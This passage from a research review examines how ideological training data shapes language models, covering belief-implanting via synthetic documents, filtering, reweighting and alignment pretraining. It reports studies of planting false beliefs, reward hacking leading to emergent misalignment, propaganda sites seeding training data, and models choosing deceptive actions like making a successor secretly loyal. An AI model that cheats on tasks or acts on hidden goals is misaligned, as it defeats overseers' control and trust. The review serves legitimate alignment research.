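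These measurements could help separate imitation from a change of view. If a model's answers average 4.0 for liberal users and 2.5 for conservative ones, the midpoint is 3.25 and the swing is 1.5. Training on a subculture's writing might widen the swing without moving the midpoint, which would mean the model had become better at telling community members what they want to hear. A shift in the midpoint would be better evidence that the model's default view had changed.

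In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) compared models finetuned on a political position with the original models prompted to adopt it, and also tried both methods together. They collected statements by American politicians and sorted the speakers into five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, according to whose bills they co-sponsored in Congress. They finetuned three small models, Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, separately on each position. In the tests, the models ranked political statements, answered political questionnaires and decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills.

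Finetuning separated the positions on the questionnaires more than prompting did. On the Political Compass's economic axis, the gap between the progressive-left and centrist versions was 2.4 points with prompting and 7.4 with finetuning. Also naming the ideology in the finetuned models' prompts added little.

The bills are a harder test because they require applying an ideology to unfamiliar legislation, and the finetuned models did only slightly better on them than the prompted ones. Paschalides and colleagues treat a model as matching real politicians if its score is within one standard deviation of their mean. By that standard, their figures give both the prompted and the finetuned models 7 matches out of 15, although the average distance from the mean was smaller for the finetuned models, at about 1.0 standard deviations compared with 1.3. They mark more of the finetuned models as successes,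 but some of those fall outside the stated range.

The prompts also leave the question in the paper's title open. Their shared template tells the model that it has a "strong and unwavering political ideology" and must reflect only its own political views. Finetuning evidently taught the models which ideology to express in this role, but it may not have taught them to express it when a user asks an ordinary question. A few-shot baseline, like the one in the economics experiment, would have been a stronger comparison than naming an ideology.

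### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of *belief depth*, or how far a trained-in claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, believe 24 false claims, mostly one at a time. Some claims were about events after the model's training data ended, and some were about earlier events. Others were technical errors, either subtle, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air, or egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

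They compared persuasive prompts, direct edits to the parameters associated with particular facts, and *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose the same claim.

To test generality, the researchers give the model tasks that don't mention the claim. If a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they might ask it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they tell the model that it has been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles, ask it to find errors in a text that repeats the claim, or have Claude argue against the claim for four turns. They also use a *probe*, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, to see whether it classifies the claim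 as true or false.

Direct editing performed poorly throughout. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, as one would expect from imitation. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, except when it was egregiously false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly found that models gave up beliefs supplied in the prompt more readily under push-back than beliefs acquired in training.

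The ordinary probe was less discriminating than the debates. It classed most prompted claims as true, even though prompted models abandoned them when challenged. A stricter probe, trained to pick out the planted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, caught most of them but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe detected a falsehood, that didn't prove the model disbelieved it, since the probe may have relied partly on how often the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise.

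Plausible false claims took hold better because they contradicted less of what the model had already learned. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the untrained model gave to a false answer predicted how well the claim would take hold, explaining around 60% of the variation on most measures. A false report that a golfer turned down a contract contradicts a few news stories, and almost nothing else depends on it. An inverse cube law for gravity contradicts physics textbooks and much of what the model has learned about orbits. Each contradiction is another way for a critic, or the model's own reasoning, to expose the claim. The model trained on this law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text asserting it.

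Most subculture theses resemble the golfer example more than the inverse cube law. People dispute them, and the web already contains many pages on each side, so they will seldom clearly contradict a model's general knowledge. The model may partly accept a thesis before any new training, so a baseline measurement is essential.

None of this rules out consistent imitation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that verifying a belief instilled by training is essentially as hard as verifying any other belief, because the model may be playing a role or may believe the claim only in some contexts.

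### Splitting a thesis into testable parts

A subculture's thesis usually combines several kinds of claim. For example, the traditionalist blogger from earlier blames the reformed rite for falling Mass attendance, and might conclude that the Church should restore the older Mass.

Belief-depth tests suit the factual claim that attendance fell. A researcher could ask the model to estimate how many priests or seats a typical diocese needed in 1960 and in 1990, without mentioning the decline. But the decline is well documented, so a model not trained on the blogger's writing should pass too, and passing would not be evidence of the blogger's influence. The test is informative only for factual claims that the community makes and most other sources don't.

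The claim that the new rite caused the fall in attendance has no agreed answer that could be used to train a truth probe, but its implications can be tested. The researcher could describe an imaginary country whose bishops delayed the reform by 15 years and ask the model how attendance changed there. A model that attributes the fall to the rite should delay the fall as well, while one that attributes it to prosperity or television should not. The researcher could also ask open questions about why attendance fell, to see how much weight the model gives to the liturgy, and have a debate opponent ask why churches that kept their liturgy also lost members.

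The value judgement is that worship should honour God even if fewer people come. The receptiveness test is the best existing test for this judgement. Two simulated users could both recommend the older Mass, one because it attracts young families and the other because God is owed reverence. If training makes the model more receptive to the second user but not the first, it has moved towards the community's reasons as well as its conclusion.

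The researcher could also test the model's practical advice by asking for help with a parish plan in which reverence and attendance conflict, once for a user who seems traditionalist and once for one who doesn't. This test could follow the method in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), where a model rates whether advice for each scenario should encourage or discourage each of ten basic values, then writes the advice. Researchers can then compare the values the model states with those it applies.

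### What is missing for values

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study normative beliefs, and their tests don't transfer easily to them because no measurement can show that reverence matters less than attendance in the way that evidence can show that cakes burn at 450°F. A model that repeats a value through four turns may only be failing to respond to a good argument for giving it up. A fairer test of robustness would increase what someone must give up to act on the value and see when the model stops recommending it.

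There is no answer key for a probe either. As a substitute, *Persona Perspectives* (2026) trains probes on uncontroversially moral and immoral actions, then applies them to 300 contested ones, on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership, while the prompt gives the model a political persona. If the persona changes the readings, the probe measures the viewpoint the model has temporarily adopted, which may not be its default. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) accurately detects political concepts inside models from the middle layers onward, but this doesn't show that a model holds a view, because it needs to represent the view even to describe it.

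A test of whether a model's values generalize also has to distinguish a principle from the habits that accompany it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models generalize the value behind a set of choices or a shallow preference that accompanies it, and found that they mostly generalize the shallow preference. A model trained on traditionalist essays might likewise learn to favor Latin and incense without adopting the theology.

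*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) is the closest attempt to test how deeply a model holds a value. It studies reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to earn a high score, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. Like training on insecure code, learning to cheat can cause emergent misalignment, and a prompt that permits the cheating during training can prevent it. Jose and Stastny tried to provide the same protection before the model learned to cheat. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat.

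Before the reinforcement learning, the model trained on the documents approved of reward hacking far more than the original model did. It also applied this attitude in related tasks and maintained it in debate, so it held the view according to the behavioural tests of belief depth. But learning to cheat made it behave worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The attitude it expressed had not replaced the older association between cheating and bad character.

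Other documents did influence later learning. When Jose and Stastny trained the model on texts that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, learning to reward hack made the model's moral reasoning more consequentialist. They suggest that synthetic documents create new associations more easily than they override established ones. They tested only one model and one training environment, and reward hacking may be unusually closely tied to misconduct in the pretraining data.

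Their method could itself be used as a test. A researcher could train a model on a community's writing, then finetune it on something the community links to its values, such as a liking for Gregorian chant, and check whether its moral advice changes too. The researcher would also need a control model that wasn't trained on the community's writing because, as the country music experiments showed, a model may already have learned such links from the rest of the web.

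## What does filtering the writing out achieve?

The most direct way to stop a model learning from a community's writing is to delete that writing before training. Developers filter out abuse, spam and pornography, and at least two teams have tried to filter out political propaganda. Filtering works well for keeping some kinds of technical knowledge out of a model. Its effect on a model's opinions is much less certain, because nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without an ideological community's writing and compared the answers.

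### Source lists, keyword lists and classifiers

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and sorts the ways of keeping harmful text out of training data into eight types. Three could be aimed at a subculture: lists of banned sites, lists of banned words, and trained classifiers. Outsiders often can't tell which of these a developer used. The survey lists ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, whose reports mention no such filtering.

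Filtering by source removes everything from the listed sites. If a traditionalist Catholic blog were on the list, its courteous essays would be removed along with its rude ones, and so would its recipes. Copies of the essays on unlisted sites would remain, and there can be many of them. In the study of Chinese state media, only 12% of the documents that matched state-media text came from known government or news sites. Effective accelerationist writing would be even harder to filter this way, because much of it appears on platforms that everyone else uses too.

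A keyword list removes text that contains particular words. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two existing lists on sentences from Common Crawl that mention well-known people. The most frequent matches included "sex" and "nude" for one list and "slave" and "married to" for the other. Both lists could remove an essay on Christian marriage, but they would keep an accelerationist essay on thermodynamics and markets. A developer could write a new list with terms such as "Novus Ordo" and "e/acc", but it would also remove encyclopedia entries, news reports and hostile reviews that use those terms, and it would miss any essay in plain English.

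A trained classifier scores a whole passage by how closely it resembles labelled examples. Toxicity classifiers would not flag either essay. A political-leaning classifier, like the one Ceron and colleagues built for their census, might flag a post on border policy but not one on the liturgy. The developer would therefore have to train a classifier on the community's own writing, with texts by ordinary Catholics and critics of traditionalism as counterexamples. This may be hard to do well, since classifiers give different results even for abuse. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, a profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that a widely used hate-speech classifier flagged.

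Quality filters can't replace filters that target harmful text. One quality filter, which favoured text resembling Wikipedia, kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

### Most of what a filter removes is something else

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, come from the subculture. A classifier finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It removes 800 of the intended documents and 9,990 others, so only about 7% of what it removes is what the developer meant to remove. In general,

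precision = (r × s) / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

where s is the subculture's share of the documents, r is the classifier's recall and f is its false-positive rate, the fraction of other documents that it wrongly flags. The table keeps recall at 80% and varies the other two. The smaller share is the rough estimate given earlier for the manosphere's main forums.

| Subculture's share | False-positive rate | Intended documents removed | Others removed | Precision |
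|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.005% | 1% | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |

A false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic for short posts. If manosphere posts made up 0.1% of the total, only about one in 400 of the posts removed by a filter with the error rates of Aggarwal and Stevenson's best classifier would come from the manosphere. Longer essays should be easier to classify.

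A filter with low precision can still be useful. In the first example the developer loses about 1% of the corpus, which would hardly matter if the mistakes were spread evenly, but they will be concentrated in writing on similar subjects. A classifier trained to find traditionalist essays may flag a large fraction of diocesan newspapers, histories of the liturgy and replies to traditionalists, though it will rarely flag computer code.

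In the earlier example about Mass attendance, traditionalists wrote a fifth of the text on the subject, and 34% of all the text blamed the reformed rite. Removing 80% of the traditionalists' text and nothing else would lower that share to 23%. If the filter also removed half of what everyone else wrote on the subject, whatever its view, the share would fall only to 26%. An imprecise filter might therefore still correct most of the imbalance, but the model would have less than half as much text on the subject to learn from. If the filter removed rebuttals more often than other pages, because they quote the claims they dispute, the share blaming the rite would fall less and might even rise.

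### Two attempts to filter out propaganda

The clearest case of filtering for a political slant is TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for treating Russian text differently from the rest. One is deliberate manipulation by a network of pro-Russian sites, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into training data than to attract readers. The other is censorship, since Russian law threatens people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people can say about homosexuality. They argue that this censorship has made Russian-language text on these subjects one-sided, and that a model trained on it would absorb the official view.

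They first filtered the data in every language using lists of banned sites, which included outlets under EU sanctions. The remaining Russian data contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters, using a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

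No one knows whether the filter changed the model. Bergmanis and colleagues couldn't afford to train a second copy without it, and they ran no tests of political bias because, they say, suitable ones don't exist for most of their languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda, and acknowledge that such strict filtering may have removed social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. The filter presumably also removed some Russian-language writing by opponents of the war, since it selects by subject rather than opinion.

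Filtering by subject makes most sense where one side has silenced the other. If nearly all the text on a subject takes the same view, the filter removes few opposing views, and text in other languages can replace what was deleted. English-language writing about marriage, the Mass or the regulation of AI contains open disagreement, so filtering by subject would remove writing by the community's opponents as well as the community's own.

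The makers of Lapa, a Ukrainian model, tried to select by content instead. They trained Google's Gemma 3 on about 35 billion more tokens. dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*, an interview with project leader Yuriy Paniv, describes how they collected hostile narratives that fact-checkers had already paired with counterarguments, generated more such pairs, and trained a classifier to estimate how true a text is. They used the classifier to remove propaganda from the added pretraining data, and the pairs to teach the model factual answers. The project's website, Lapa LLM, reports that tests showed the approach to be effective but gives no figures.

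*Friend or Foe?* (2026) was a less encouraging outside audit. Kamińska and Klynina asked four related models to divide 100% between a factual account and a Russian state narrative on ten disputed subjects, such as whether Ukraine's 2014 revolution was an American coup. When prompted in Russian for a structured analysis, Lapa gave the factual account an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for the original Gemma and 78% for Saiga, a version of Gemma adapted for Russian speakers. Lapa also scored lowest in English and Ukrainian.

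This is not a fair test of the filter, because Lapa differs from Gemma in all its added training and there is no unfiltered Lapa. The filter also couldn't affect the trillions of tokens that Gemma had already learned from. The scores are sensitive to wording too. On one question, Gemma's support for the factual account rose from 35% to 75% when the prompt became more conversational. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that removing examples of a narrative will make a model resist it. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's added text may have contained little political argument, while Saiga's may have included many Russian-language rebuttals. If so, Lapa's filter could have made things worse by deleting articles that quoted propaganda to refute it, though nobody has checked this.

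### Facts are easier to remove than views

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of those terms. For the midtraining data, they also tried having a trained classifier review the documents that the keyword list had caught, and it restored about half of them. The keyword list reduced the compute needed, since the classifier didn't have to process the other 90% of the data.

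O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when the test did not list possible answers, and they lost no measurable ability on unrelated questions. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by finetuning on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than models protected only by post-training could withstand.

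Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had similar success removing medical knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less harm to other abilities, and the method worked better for larger models. Such a filter might delete a traditionalist's argument from a long article and keep the reply, but only if the classifier could recognise the argument sentence by sentence.

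Filtering suits a laboratory method because few documents describe it and a model can't easily guess it from the rest of the web. A worldview is harder to filter out because it appears in so many other sources. Encyclopedias summarise the traditionalist Catholic case, journalists report it, other Catholics argue with it, and the papal documents it draws on are widely available. A model could also pick up some of the slant from text that an ideology filter wouldn't remove. For example, training GPT-4.1 to express a liking for country music moved its political answers to the right.

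Filtering would therefore not make a model ignorant of traditionalism, but a developer who worries about the model's default answers may not mind, as long as it attributes the traditionalist case to traditionalists. A critic's summary presents the view as one that a particular group holds, whereas the blogger simply asserts it. Removing the essays and keeping the summaries might thus change the model's stance without much reducing its knowledge. The biology experiments can't show whether this would work, because they tested only what the models knew.

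O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suppresses precise knowledge but not propensities, such as toxicity or following a particular set of principles, which a model can show without any rare information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) make much the same distinction, but they rely largely on the same few experiments, so their agreement adds little independent support. *Open Technical Problems* also lists niche scientific topics among the things that filtering has failed to remove durably. The success in biology may have depended on removing a wide range of related text. Filtering traditionalism as broadly would remove a good part of what people have written about Christianity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers another hint from writing about AI itself, finding that filtering added only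 marginal gains once developers had added favourable documents.

Even successful filtering may not stop a chatbot from using the filtered material if it can search the web. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Similarly, a model that had never seen a traditionalist blog in training could find one in a search and repeat its argument.

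### What a filtered model may fail to understand

People who moderate or study forums need models that understand what the members write. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) tested this understanding on the language of two extremist sites, an incel forum and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to define terms that experts had confirmed as in-group language, and the experts then graded the definitions.

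The model defined incel terms correctly only 44.7% of the time when it saw the term alone, but 90.3% of the time when it had full instructions and ten posts that used the term. For terms from Stormfront, whose members rely more on acronyms and symbols, ten posts raised the rate only to 73.5%. In one post, the model took "roping", which means suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships, and took "going ER", a reference to the mass murderer Elliot Rodger, to mean extreme distress or rage. A moderator who relied on that translation would miss the references to suicide and mass murder.

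De Kock and colleagues suggest that removing toxic text from pretraining data makes models less suited to this work. That is plausible, but they did not compare filtered and unfiltered models. Incels also invent words very quickly, so a model might fail on many of them even without filtering. The large improvement from ten examples suggests that a moderator can supply much of the missing knowledge in the prompt. De Kock and colleagues also further trained a smaller model on posts from the two forums, which improved its detection of radical content by up to about five percentage points. They propose separate models for generating text and for monitoring extremism, so that developers could filter the training data for the first without making the second worse at its task.

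The loss would probably be smaller for the other two communities. "Novus Ordo" and "accelerationism" are in reference works, and the people who use these terms aren't trying to hide what they mean. But a filtered model might lose familiarity with how believers argue, which it needs to state their case fairly or recognize their premises in someone else's text.

Filters can also remove text about people nobody meant to exclude. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the obscenity word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. That imbalance would make such a filter an awkward choice for a developer worried about the manosphere.

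### Pretraining on 4chan

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether including toxic text in pretraining could make the finished model less toxic.

Their reasoning starts from the overlap between concepts inside a network. Treating each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

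Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value near 0 means that the concept has a direction almost to itself, and a value near 1 means that it nearly coincides with another. In a toy network with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had a high overlap, which fell as the concept became more common. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has seen little of it can't suppress it without disturbing other things.

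Li and colleagues trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web crawl, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan's politics board. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice. The copies trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxicity, and simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from their internal activity.

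They then tried to make the models less toxic with steering, supervised finetuning, a form of preference training, and a prompt asking for respectful output. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a method damages the model's general ability.

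| Later treatment | No 4chan: toxicity | Loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 | 2.71 |
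| Preference training | 38.9 / 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The advantage was large for steering and preference training but under three points for supervised finetuning. Strong steering also did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability, so the fairest comparison is between treatments that do similar damage. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets of prompts than the clean model with medium steering, and its general ability was damaged less.

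Under steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance.

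These were small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens. C4 contains little coarse, casual conversation, so some of the benefit may have come from forum talk in general. The experiment didn't include a model trained with 10% polite forum posts, which would have shown how much of the benefit depended on the toxicity.

### Does the 4chan result apply to civil writing?

The argument about overlapping directions doesn't depend on toxicity, so it might also apply to a worldview. A model trained on plenty of traditionalist writing might represent traditionalism more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress traditionalist assumptions without also suppressing, say, all respect for religion. Earlier work has detected political concepts inside models, so a direction for traditionalism may well exist.

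But the benefit in the 4chan experiment appeared only after a treatment aimed at toxicity, and the untreated model was worse. Developers routinely train against abuse and can use classifiers to check whether the training worked. Few would train against a premise such as hypergamy, or have a way to detect it in a polite answer. Without such a treatment, the closest parallel is the table's first row, where the added text made the model more like the text's source.

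The goal is also less clear than it is for toxicity. Less toxicity is nearly always better, so a developer can reduce it as far as the loss allows. But pushing a model as far as possible from traditionalism would give it the opposite slant, and people disagree about where to stop.

The amounts of text differ too. When 4chan made up 10% of the experiment's corpus, its share was about 2,000 times the estimated share of the manosphere's main forums in a web crawl, and the experiment included no levels between 0% and 5%. It therefore gives no reason to think that leaving a community's writing at its natural level would make a model easier to correct, and it doesn't show that removing so little text would do harm.

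## What does changing its share of the data achieve?

Deleting a community's writing sets its weight in the training mixture to zero, but a developer can choose any other weight instead. The mixture is a weighted sum over sources, and pretraining minimises

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₖLₖ(θ), where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1

Here Lᵢ(θ) is the model's average loss per token on source i, such as news sites or scientific papers, and wᵢ is the fraction of training tokens that come from that source. The weight also affects how often the model trains on each document. In a run of 500 billion tokens, a source with 1 billion tokens and a weight of 1% must supply 5 billion, so the model trains on each of its documents five times.

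Reweighting means changing these numbers. A developer worried about a slant could downweight the community's own writing, upsample other people's writing on the same subjects, or add newly written documents that take a different view. The table applies each method to the earlier example of Mass attendance. In that example, traditionalists write 20 of every 100 pages on the subject, and writers blame the reformed rite in 34 of the 100.

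| Change | Pages on the subject | Share blaming the rite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 34% |
| Delete all traditionalist pages | 80 | 20% |
| Halve the traditionalists' weight | 90 | 28% |
| Double everyone else's weight | 180 | 28% |
| Add 22 new pages that blame something else | 122 | 28% |

The last three changes have the same effect on the balance but different requirements. Downweighting requires a classifier to find the traditionalists' pages, so it is subject to the same errors as filtering, although a page flagged by mistake keeps half its weight instead of being removed. Upsampling requires only a list of good sources, but the 80 extra pages take up room that other subjects could have used. New documents need the least text because they all shift the balance in the same direction, but the developer has to decide what the model should learn instead.

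### Adding documents about AI

The closest test of reweighting in models trained from scratch is in *Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues, which is about AI rather than politics. It starts from the fact that the web contains many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power. A model trained on these accounts might predict the same behaviour when a prompt tells it that it is an AI.

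Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first version used unfiltered text. For the second, they removed the documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with more of the remaining text. The other two used unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes decision. It behaves badly in one version's documents ("negative" below) and well in the other's ("positive").

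The test consists of 4,174 questions, each offering an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and Tice and colleagues generated their synthetic documents from those questions. Claude wrote the other 1,503, the held-out questions, from a textbook, and these had no matching documents.

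The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt said it was an AI. It also includes two versions that received synthetic documents only in midtraining, which amounted to about a tenth as much text.

| Training data | Base model: article questions | Base model: held-out | After post-training: article questions | After post-training: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
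| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Negative documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 47 | 41 |
| Positive documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Adding positive documents worked far better than removing text about AI. Doing both lowered the base model's rate on the article questions to 4%, but after post-training this model was hardly better than the one with positive documents alone (11% against 12%). The fall from 45% to 31% after filtering may not be due only to the loss of sinister stories, because the keyword list also removed a lot of ordinary technical writing that used terms such as "machine learning".

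Negative documents spread throughout training raised the base model's rate by six points on the article questions and not at all on the held-out ones. A tenth as much negative text, added only in midtraining, raised both rates by 20 points or more. The first model's rate also dropped sharply early in midtraining, though the proportion of negative documents had not changed, and Tice and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be chance variation between runs.

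Post-training, which consisted of supervised finetuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training, narrowed the differences between the models but didn't remove them. Surprisingly, the model given negative documents throughout ended at 27%, well below the 41% of the model given none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as in the 4chan experiment. But the model given negative documents only in midtraining ended above the baseline, at 47%. An unexplained dip in one run is a weak reason to deliberately leave a slant in the data.

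Both models trained on positive documents made misaligned choices somewhat more often after post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concern toxicity and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI. They then finetuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same.

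General ability fell somewhat. The unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 45% for the model with positive documents throughout training and 47% for the one that had them only in midtraining. The model with negative documents throughout also scored lower than the unfiltered model, at 46%, so the documents' message was probably not the cause. Tice and colleagues mention the changed order of the training data as one possible cause.

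### Did the models only learn the test?

Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 positive documents for every article question, each showing an AI that faced much the same choice and took the acceptable option. A model could do well on these questions by repeating what the AIs in the documents did. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance between the documents and the questions may be the main reason their documents worked so much better than two collections of stories about virtuous characters. One collection consisted of classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kindly AI companion.

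The results on the held-out questions partly answer this objection, because positive documents cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6% even though no documents matched those questions. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on many of the same themes, so the result shows only that the effect extends to similar new questions.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) includes tests that less closely resemble the training documents. Researchers used a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model, training one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents and another on 230,000 of the negative ones. They then trained both copies, and a third that had seen neither set, to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study.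 In chat-based tests, the positive and negative copies mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores.

The chat results led the OpenAI researchers to suggest that any discussion of AI misbehaviour, with either ending, might make a model more alert to the issue. They left out safety training and added the documents late, though adding them earlier might have worked better. Still, the results are a warning for anyone who plans to counter a subculture with new essays. Articles disputing hypergamy might change a model's answers to questions that resemble the articles without changing the advice it gives about a failing marriage.

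### Early or late?

Developers would prefer to add documents late, so that they don't have to repeat all of pretraining. It is unclear from Tice and colleagues' results whether this works as well as including the documents throughout. Late insertion had the larger effect on base models, but after post-training, the model with positive documents throughout did better than the model that had them only in midtraining. A third model, which received them in a final 1 billion tokens after midtraining, came close to the best, at 14% on the article questions.

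In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison of early and late insertion. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, into about a tenth of the documents. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in light of a written set of values. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in the final stage.

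After identical post-training, the model trained on reflections early followed the written values more closely than the one trained on them late, and it chose the risky action less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The late model did no better on the dilemmas than models trained without reflections. The early model's advantage on the dilemmas was about 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller pair of models trained on less text. But late reflections were at least as good at making a model refuse harmful requests, so the best time to add documents may depend on whether the aim is to change values or strengthen refusals.

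This favours early insertion for changing a worldview, but the benefit partly depended on linking the reflections to the Assistant. Minder and colleagues placed a special marker before each reflection, used the same marker for the Assistant's turns in post-training, and wrote the post-training answers in the same voice. When they used ordinary answers instead, the benefit shrank. Essays about divorce or the liturgy have no such link to the Assistant, so inserting them early may help much less.

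### Documents about a value

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) study a subject closer to ideology. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, that treat animal welfare as a normal part of competent decision-making without ever telling the reader to care about animals. A subculture corpus can also convey its premises by taking them for granted.

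The resulting model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison is uneven because the documents supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. The documents also presented compassion as something that helpful AI systems naturally develop, so they too were partly about the Assistant. The advantage disappeared after finetuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, far fewer than a commercial model would be trained on.

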